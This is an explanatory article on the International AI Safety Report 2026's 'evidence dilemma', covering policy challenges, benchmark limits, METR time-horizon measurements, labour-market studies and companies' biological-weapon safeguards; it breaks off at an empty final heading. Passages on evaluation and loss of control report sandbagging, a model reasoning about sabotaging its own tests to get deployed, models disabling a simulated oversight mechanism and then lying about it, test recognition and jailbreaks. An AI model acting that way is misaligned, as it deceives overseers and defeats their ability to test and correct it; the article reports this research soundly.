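# The "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report 2026: acting early or waiting for proof

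## What the report says about acting early and waiting

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. It covers these systems' capabilities, their risks and methods for managing those risks. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, aims to help policymakers with what it calls an "evidence dilemma". AI gains new capabilities quickly, while evidence about the dangers comes in slowly. A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt bad rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

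The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The UK Government commissioned the work, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, hosts the secretariat, according to the launch release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An interim version came out in May 2024 for the second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on 96 experts and appeared in January 2025, just before the third summit, in Paris.

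A team of over 30 people, under Bengio and the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote the second edition with the help of more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior scientists, civil society groups, companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept. Panel members gave technical feedback only, so a country's place on the panel does not commit its government to the contents.

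Both editions follow a rule against recommending specific policies. The 2026 Report has a narrower subject than its predecessor, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. Some of these, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, already cause harm, while others, such as loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it), remain uncertain. The writers chose this focus partly because the dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest, so the evidence in much of the Report is likely to be limited.

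The 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025, and important results can appear between the cutoff and publication. This happened with the previous edition, which was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio had thought one of those tests was out of reach until shortly before. He added a note asking readers to keep the new results in mind when reading the risk assessments. He also offered the episode as an example of the evidence dilemma, because capabilities had advanced and nobody yet had evidence about the consequences.

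### The two errors

Bengio and colleagues state the dilemma in four main places, with different wording in each. The last row of the table gives the 2025 version for comparison.

| Place | Evidence awaited | Error of acting early | Error of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, executive summary | "conclusive data" | "entrenching ineffective interventions" | society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts" |
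| 2026, introduction | "conclusive evidence" | "ineffective or even harmful interventions" | societies "vulnerable to potential risks" |
| 2026, section 3.1 (summary) | "stronger evidence" | "ineffective or even harmful policies" | society "vulnerable to various risks" |
| 2026, glossary | "strong scientific evidence" | "ineffective or unnecessary regulations" | "serious harms" without "adequate safeguards" |
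| 2025, key findings | "stronger evidence" | measures "ineffective or unnecessary" | society "unprepared", or mitigation "impossible" |

The column on acting early mixes several kinds of failure. A measure is unnecessary if the danger never comes, ineffective if the danger is real but the measure does nothing about it, and harmful if it does damage of its own. These failures call for different evidence. If a law required developers to run a certain safety test, legislators could use better knowledge of the danger to judge whether a test is needed, but they would need studies of the test itself to judge whether it works. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in section 3.1 that evidence on remedies is also slow to emerge, and in section 3.2 they find only limited evidence that current risk management practices work in real use. A government can therefore be sure that a risk is real and still face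 the dilemma, because it does not know which measures would work.

Much of the case against early action depends on entrenchment, the tendency of a measure to stay in force even when it works badly, but the term appears only in the executive summary. If legislators could drop a bad rule as soon as they recognised it as bad, trying one early would carry fairly little risk. The 2026 Report gives an example of how a rule can become outdated, though in a passage on the slowness of lawmaking. Some governments use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models carry extra duties. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold that counts only training may therefore miss some of the capability it was meant to track.

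Waiting is a mistake if harm comes before a safeguard is in place. How bad the mistake is depends on how long governments wait, which depends in turn on whether they wait for "conclusive" or "stronger" evidence. Section 3.1 of the report uses both words without choosing between them. Few public decisions rest on conclusive evidence, and nearly anyone would agree that governments should sometimes act without it. Stronger evidence is a matter of degree, so a government is always choosing how much more to learn before it acts, and it may do a little now and more later.

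The glossary entry is broader than the other three statements because it covers decisions about any new technology made before there is strong evidence about its "benefits or risks". In the other statements, only the evidence on risk is missing. When the benefits are uncertain too, nobody can measure how much good a mistaken restriction prevented. The uncertainty also affects decisions other than restrictions. A ministry that buys AI tutors for its schools before anyone knows whether pupils learn from them is also acting early on weak evidence. The second half of the entry goes back to weighing poor regulation against unguarded harm, and its only reference to lost benefits is the word "unnecessary".

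Section 3.1 lists ten challenges for policymakers. It traces the dilemma to two groups of them: gaps in scientific understanding, and information asymmetries, where developers know things about their systems that governments and outside researchers do not. Better evidence would end the dilemma but would not ensure that anyone acted on it, because the remaining challenges, such as commercial pressure and poor coordination between countries, would persist even if the evidence were complete.

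### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Report presents the consequences of waiting as more serious than those of acting early. It says early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but delay could leave society unprepared "or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leapt ahead. Its example of a leap is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The report argues that the faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting to it, and the more valuable preparation becomes.

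The 2026 Report, published a year later, applies the word "even" to early action instead of waiting. Early action may be "even harmful", while waiting leaves society "vulnerable". If delay can make a danger impossible to mitigate, whereas legislators can repeal a bad law, a prudent government has a reason to act on weaker evidence. That reason is weaker if bad laws are hard to repeal and delay only leaves society exposed for a time. The Report does not explain the new wording, and the lead writers had changed between editions, so it may reflect drafting more than a change of mind. It is certainly not a finding that mitigation will always be possible later. Elsewhere in the Report, Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, once it is released.

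The larger change concerns remedies. In 2025 the writers named two, which companies and governments were then developing and which "may reduce this dilemma".

One approach was a measure triggered by new evidence, now usually called an if-then commitment. A company or regulator decides in advance what finding will count and what will follow from it. The 2025 Report quotes a company that had promised extra layers of defence once a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This doesn't require settling beforehand whether the danger will come, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the scheme works only if tests can show that a model has crossed it.

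The other remedy was to require developers to give evidence of safety before releasing a model. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this with a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in a particular use. The requirement moves the burden of proof to developers, so missing evidence delays the product instead of the regulation. The 2025 report describes limits to this remedy too. A regulator needs a lot of expertise to judge a safety case, and a developer's argument may leave out some of the risks.

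The 2026 executive summary leaves out both remedies, if-then commitments and safety cases. To ease the dilemma, Bengio and colleagues instead summarize what researchers know about the risks and mark the gaps. The two remedies still appear in section 3.2, in a list of practices that also includes bug bounties and risk matrices, and the writers call that discussion descriptive. The rule against recommendations does not explain the change, since the 2025 writers worked under the same rule and still named the remedies.

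A synthesis does help, since it cites well over a thousand works that few ministries could find and weigh unaided. An official who learns that the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks is solid, while the evidence on loss of control rests largely on laboratory studies and theory, can treat the two differently. But collecting existing evidence does not produce new evidence any sooner, and it does not tell the official how much is enough or who should have to supply it. The two remedies of 2025 at least partly answered those questions. The 2026 report comes closest to doing so in a passage in section 3.1 on new measures in China, the European Union and the United States, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These resemble what some researchers call evidence-seeking policy, meaning rules whose main purpose is to produce information about risks.

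### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem is older than AI. The British historian of science David Collingridge gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow (quoted in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, a 2018 post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front). His example was the car. In 1908, manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not predict air pollution from traffic. Later generations knew about the pollution, but they had already built their economies around the car.

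According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, new technologies are easy to control, but people know little about their effects because the technologies are still changing. The effects show only after people have deployed the technologies widely and made them part of social and economic life, which also makes the technologies hard to control.

The AI version keeps the outline of Collingridge's dilemma but changes some of the details. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, which counted against waiting. In the 2026 executive summary, the bad rule becomes entrenched, which counts against acting early. Both can happen at once, leaving a country unable to give up a technology or fix a bad law. For Collingridge, the drawback of waiting was the expense of late correction, while Bengio and colleagues stress the harm that people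 suffer before any correction comes.

Waiting also produces less useful evidence about AI than it did about cars. Cars changed slowly enough that regulators could apply last year's observations to this year's models. AI developers release new systems within months, so few people may still be using a system by the time a careful study of it appears. AI companies hold some of the evidence from the start, and waiting alone will not make them disclose it. The period in which change is easy may be very short, or already over. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, after a faster uptake than that of the personal computer, and that companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

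In one respect, AI is easier to control once it is in wide use than cars were. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which car makers could not do with cars already on the road. Open-weight models are an exception because their developers cannot control the copies people have downloaded.

### Reception in February 2026

The ministers who welcomed the Report said little about the dilemma. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in his foreword that a shared understanding of AI is valuable for building trust and enabling adoption. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, came closer to the subject. He singled out capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments as practical approaches, the kind of remedy that the executive summary had dropped. He also wrote of "significant evidence gaps"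 and wanted work on them to continue alongside innovation.

Press coverage focused on capabilities and safeguards. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* led with the conclusion that existing safety practices cannot keep up, and Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* covered topics from cyberattacks to jobs. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, written for lawyers, stressed that the report supplies evidence and makes no specific recommendations. In China Daily, Clare said the one priority for policymakers, whatever their other views, should be "trying to understand better this situation". The executive summary gives the same answer to the dilemma. Bengio, speaking for himself at the launch, leaned further towards action, saying that a wise government or business would prepare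 for all the plausible scenarios.

The Report was meant to inform the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February. The hosts wanted the summit to focus on "demonstrable impact", and the results reflected this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found in its *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that the New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI, the most advanced systems. AI companies made new voluntary commitments at the summit to share anonymised data on how people use their products and to improve testing in many languages. At Seoul in 2024, companies had made an if-then commitment to define intolerable levels of risk and withhold a model if they could not keep it below them. The Delhi commitments set no such condition. IAPS added that several companies had never published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul.

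Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also described a move away from "AI safety" as the organising idea and towards adoption and development, and TIME described the event as much as a trade fair as a place for diplomacy. A summit whose declaration leaves out the most advanced systems is unlikely to debate how much evidence governments need before regulating them.

The United States had by then withdrawn from the Report. Saif M. Khan, an official at its Department of Commerce, was one of 30 national nominees on the 2025 advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations on the new panel, together with the UN, the OECD and the EU. The absence of the United States is the only difference between the two lists. Bengio confirmed that the country had declined to back the new edition, and said that its officials had commented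 on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for an explanation, and the reason remains unknown. The officials may have objected to the contents. The decision may also have been part of a wider withdrawal from international arrangements, since the country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

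The American speech in New Delhi fits either explanation. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) does not mention the Report. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades. This is the strongest form of the case against acting early, and it rests on lost benefits, which the glossary touches on and the other statements of the dilemma leave out. Kratsios did not discuss what harm waiting might do. The United States nevertheless endorsed the Delhi declaration, so a general retreat from international texts cannot be the whole explanation. Brookings took the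 endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. However, the declaration is non-binding and does not address frontier AI, so endorsing it was a much smaller step than backing a long report on frontier AI's risks.

The framing soon appeared elsewhere. On 1 July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa released a preliminary report on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that good governance of AI depends on scientific evidence, but that the moment for using that evidence may have passed before it becomes clear. This wording restores the possibility of missing the chance to act, which the 2026 Report had played down, and omits the danger of a bad early rule.

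## Why evidence about AI risks arrives late

In section 3.1, Bengio and colleagues sort their ten challenges for policymakers into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. Some of these delay the evidence, while others make it harder to act on existing evidence.

### The ten challenges

Three of the challenges are scientific. Developers train a model towards a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. For example, they may train it to predict the next word in a text when they want an assistant that gives accurate and helpful answers. The safety training they add later may not work for every kind of input, and users can sometimes get round it by writing in a language that was rare in the training data. Researchers also cannot reliably explain why a model produced a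 particular output, because it spreads information across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Older safety-critical industries often require engineers to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet give such a figure for an AI model. The third challenge is the evaluation gap, which means that tests run before release fail to predict how a model will behave in real use.

Developers have information that others lack. Companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The data matter for safety because researchers have shown that filtering them can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. Companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones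 they release. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, so few outside scientists can afford to repeat the work to check it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Readers of the public version therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained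 very uncertain about it.

One market failure is harm to third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, the harm falls on the victim rather than the developer, so the developer has too little financial reason to prevent it. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic contest face similar competitive pressure. Liability law could make developers pay for harm, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure that existing law is suitable. Victims may be unable to trace an injury to a design choice, and several parties may share responsibility, from the model's developer to the user.

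The remaining three challenges are institutional. Major legislation usually takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Many services in healthcare, finance and education depend on the same few models, so one fault can affect them all at once. And people use systems built in other countries, which makes it hard for any one government to control the risks. Companies can move to places with weaker rules, and incompatible national standards can split markets. International coordination would help, but it can involve long negotiations and leave countries less room to experiment.

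### What would remain if the science were settled

The International AI Safety Report 2026 traces the dilemma to scientific gaps and information asymmetries, which market failures and institutional problems compound. The summary box at the start of the same section of the report is less precise and lists all four as causes. One way to test this account is to imagine that researchers had closed the scientific gaps and could train models to behave as intended, explain their outputs, and run tests that reliably predicted behaviour in use.

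| Challenge | Group | If the science were settled |
|---|---|---|
| Training objectives that only partly capture developers' goals | Science | Gone |
| Outputs that nobody can reliably explain | Science | Gone |
| Evaluation gap | Science | Gone |
| Undisclosed training data | Information | Remains, but matters less if outsiders can test the finished model |
| High costs and unequal access | Information | Remains, because outsiders still cannot reach internal models |
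| Competition between speed and safety | Market | Remains, though quick and reliable tests make caution cheaper |
| Unclear liability | Market | Partly remains: victims can trace faults, but courts must still divide responsibility |
| Lawmaking slower than AI development | Institutions | Remains |
| Reliance on a few models | Institutions | Remains, though tests catch some shared faults |
| Cross-border problems | Institutions | Remains |

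Seven of the ten would remain, although several would be smaller. So the Report is right that better science would not be enough. For example, a regulator might know exactly how to test a model but have no access to it.

The line between causes and aggravating factors is harder to defend. Anthropic's redactions created an information asymmetry, but the company made them for competitive reasons, which belong among the market failures. Slow lawmaking also helps cause the dilemma. A legislature that could pass or repeal a law within a week could wait for clear signs of harm before acting, except where the harm was sudden or irreversible. The dilemma arises because evidence and law are both slow compared with the technology. Bengio and colleagues themselves attribute it to the pace of AI in their introduction.

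The list of ten also omits what people do with models, even though some risks depend mainly on this. All three scientific gaps concern how models behave. Even with a perfect test, a labour ministry would not know how many employers will adopt a model, or what will happen to the people they no longer hire. That evidence appears only as people use the technology.

### The evaluation gap

Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not measure the ability they are meant to. On a multiple-choice test, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut, so its score overstates what it can do. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Some dangerous abilities are hard to test because testers would have to prompt the model to do parts of the dangerous work, a problem that also limits trials of AI help with biology. In some experiments, models have scored lower than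 usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions, a behavior researchers call "sandbagging".

A good benchmark score is also a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a second study, in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

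The Report takes the first study to imply that some harms surface only after release. However, the researchers were able to measure the errors, so a developer could also look for them before release. It seems safer to conclude only that ordinary benchmark results would give the developer no reason to look. The medical study is better evidence about real use, but the Report does not give separate shares for unsafe and merely ambiguous responses. A regulator would need both figures to judge how serious the problem is.

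Testers also cannot foresee every way in which people will use a general-purpose model. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Models have also become better at recognising tests. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning about whether it was being tested and whether it should sabotage its own performance in order to be deployed. If a model behaves well only when a task looks like a test, its good results are poor evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

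It has become hard to measure the abilities of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon". METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds in 50% of attempts. As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, which take people more hours to complete. In a January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

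By March the test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months considered that forecast much too low.

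Outside researchers have also questioned what the measure means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the time horizons are less dependable than their rate of growth. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

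In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". Progress continued on some tasks, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Computers can check answers in coding and mathematics automatically, so those skills are easier to train and test than the ability to choose a good research direction, which is much harder to score.

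The gap between benchmark results and performance in real work can be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference must come from the choice of tasks, because real research is messier than a benchmark. Still, a government that planned around the benchmark could expect some effects far too soon. If it relied on a test that a model had deliberately failed, it could prepare too late. Because these errors run in opposite directions, discounting every score by the same amount cannot correct both.

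### How much changes while a law is written

Bengio and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. If that continues, it would double about 5.14 times (36 months ÷ 7) during the writing of a law that takes three years. Agents would then be able to complete tasks about 35 times as long as when drafting began.

More recent growth has been faster. Newsroom America's account of METR's November update gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the tasks would double in length nine times in three years, becoming 512 times as long.

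| Time that passes | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |

According to the 2026 Report, coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. If that task length grew 35-fold, agents could complete tasks that take nearly 18 hours, or a little over two working days. If it grew 512-fold, the tasks would take 256 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Legislators who started work on a law with half-hour tasks in mind would be regulating agents capable of much longer tasks by the time they finished.

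These figures extend a trend and do not predict where it will end. Over three years, growth would be about 290-fold if the four-month doubling time were 10% longer, and 1,024-fold if it were 10% shorter. Task length also does not measure danger, and Naam's comparison suggests that work inside companies changes more slowly than benchmark results. But even at the slower doubling rate, a study that takes a year to appear describes agents that could handle tasks less than a third as long as the newest agents can. Rules tied to a fixed technical figure, such as a threshold for training compute, are especially likely to go out of date. A duty to test each new model and report the results should last longer, provided that the tests are updated as models improve.

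### How evidence arrives for different risks

Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI to generate content for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make intimate images without consent. The researchers lack systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are. A government does not need to wait for proof that the danger exists, but without a reliable starting figure it will struggle to tell whether the problem is growing or whether a new law has reduced it.

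Evidence about jobs builds up gradually. The 2026 Report cites national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between AI and overall employment, but it also cites declines among particular groups. Four months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In the United States, employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, those with many tasks that AI can do or assist with. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

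Research in 2026 has mostly followed this pattern. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that the Budget Lab at Yale University had found a largely stable mix of American occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. An October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025) ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after the launch. It found that employers were reorganising tasks well before any change showed up in earnings or hours.

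In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15% a year earlier. The gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

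Europe shows similar signs. In Germany, *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute, describes falling early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment remains stable. In France, *Generative AI* (October 2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more sharply in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

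Economists still disagree about the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the American gap remained when they excluded technology firms or controlled for interest rates and remote work. But they warn that it shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that, in US Census Bureau data, early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but that some of these trends may predate it when the figures are adjusted.

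Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. Young workers' employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to other industries and older workers. The same calculation gives declines of about 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before ChatGPT. In those earlier periods, exposed employment also fell for older workers, which apparently did not happen this time. Their data cannot show whether AI caused the recent decline.

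Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. The Danish researchers looked at adoption instead. *Large language models small labor market effects*, another version of their study, reports no net change in hours or earnings, even in early-career jobs. A literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) adds that early-career employment has declined in Denmark, but that AI adoption is not the main reason. This seriously challenges the view that AI explains the American decline, although the two labour markets may differ.

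The results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Both this and the payroll findings could be right, because a graduate who cannot find work in an exposed occupation may take a job in another.

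More years of the same data may not reveal the cause. Meng and Chen want records of how individual employers recruit, replace and lose staff, linked to each employer's use of AI. Governments could start collecting these now. Labour-market policy can also change as the figures come in, though Bengio and colleagues point out that gradual evidence makes it hard to know when to act.

Loss of control may come with much less warning. It would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In one laboratory experiment, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. According to the Report, current systems could not yet cause loss of control, but its evidence ends in late 2025, before the July 2026 incidents in which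 agents attacked real targets during tests.

Experts disagree about how much warning to expect. Some think monitoring will identify and stop dangerous behaviour. The laboratory results give this view some support, because models that try to evade oversight usually fail in basic ways or get caught. If abilities grow gradually, clumsy attempts should come before competent ones. But a model that can recognise a test may behave well until it is in real use. Testers would then see the same clean result from a safe model and from a dangerous one that was good at hiding. Governments therefore learn less by waiting for a bad result as models get better at recognising tests.

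Bengio and colleagues therefore say that managing this risk could require substantial advance preparation. One decision they identify is whether to limit AI systems' access and permissions in critical settings such as energy grids and financial systems. Such limits would reduce AI's benefits, and if no disaster followed, it would be hard to tell whether the limits had prevented one.

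## Biological risk: safeguards added before the danger was shown

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against its use in developing biological weapons. The companies added the safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models were dangerous, although no company had shown that its model was. Bengio and colleagues count these releases among the main developments since the 2025 Report.

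The missing evidence is unusually hard to get. AI models were already doing well on written tests, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. But a good score does not show that a beginner, who would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, could do the work. Researchers try to measure the difference with "uplift" studies, which compare people who have AI help with people who have only the internet. However long a company or government waits, a study of real weapons development could still break national law or an international treaty, and its results could still help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks.

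### Two decisions in 2025

Anthropic acted under its Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then commitment. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards apply once a model reaches the threshold quoted in the 2025 Report, which is significant help with biological and similar weapons for people with a basic scientific education. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing after it released an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3, but it had improved on some of the substitute tasks. Anthropic wanted to be ready in time and expected to need practice, so it decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if nobody had yet established a need for them.

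By the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic knew that the model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks. Some outside testers had told the company that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it warned that this takes longer to determine as models get closer. It applied the rule in its *Activating ASL3 protections*, which requires the higher standard if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that in unclear cases "we want to bias towards caution".

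In June, before OpenAI had classed any model as "High" capability in biology, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that it expected its coming models to reach that level. Such models could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promised not to release one until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. Laboratory studies were still to come, but OpenAI rejected waiting to see whether an attack happened before choosing its safeguards. It set itself a standard of "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

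OpenAI later classified ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses websites and runs code, as High in biology. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this a significant step. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that the company described its safeguards as a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence".

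Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules differ, but both companies added safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic's policy explicitly covers uncertainty, so an unfinished assessment is enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, and OpenAI chose to treat its models as if they had reached it. Google DeepMind also added further safeguards after an "early warning" result for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

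### How "cannot rule out" moves the burden of proof

When evidence of a danger is missing or ambiguous, a company that adds safeguards only after tests have shown the danger could release the model without them, while a company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule the danger out would have to add them. The two rules give the same answer when the evidence is clear, but Anthropic says to expect unclear evidence as models approach a threshold.

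The choice of rule also affects who has a reason to do research. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a company that must keep them until it can show they are unnecessary has an incentive to pay for good studies. If safeguards are required only after a danger has been shown, the company does better commercially when nobody studies the danger closely.

Anthropic applies the "cannot rule out" standard by asking whether a model is far enough below the threshold. Taken literally, the standard would cover every model, since no test can prove that a model will never help anyone do harm. Anthropic's version does distinguish between models. Sonnet 3.7 passed, and so did Claude Sonnet 4, whose improvements Anthropic considered more modest than those of Opus 4. But Anthropic was judging its own models when it decided how far below the threshold was enough.

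The case for a precautionary rule also depends on what the rule requires. Anthropic released Opus 4 but added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only material on biological weapons. It also tightened its security against theft of the model. If the precaution turned out to be unnecessary, the classifiers would have blocked some legitimate questions and Anthropic would have spent more on computing. A ban on releasing any model whose danger nobody could rule out would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

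### What the trials found

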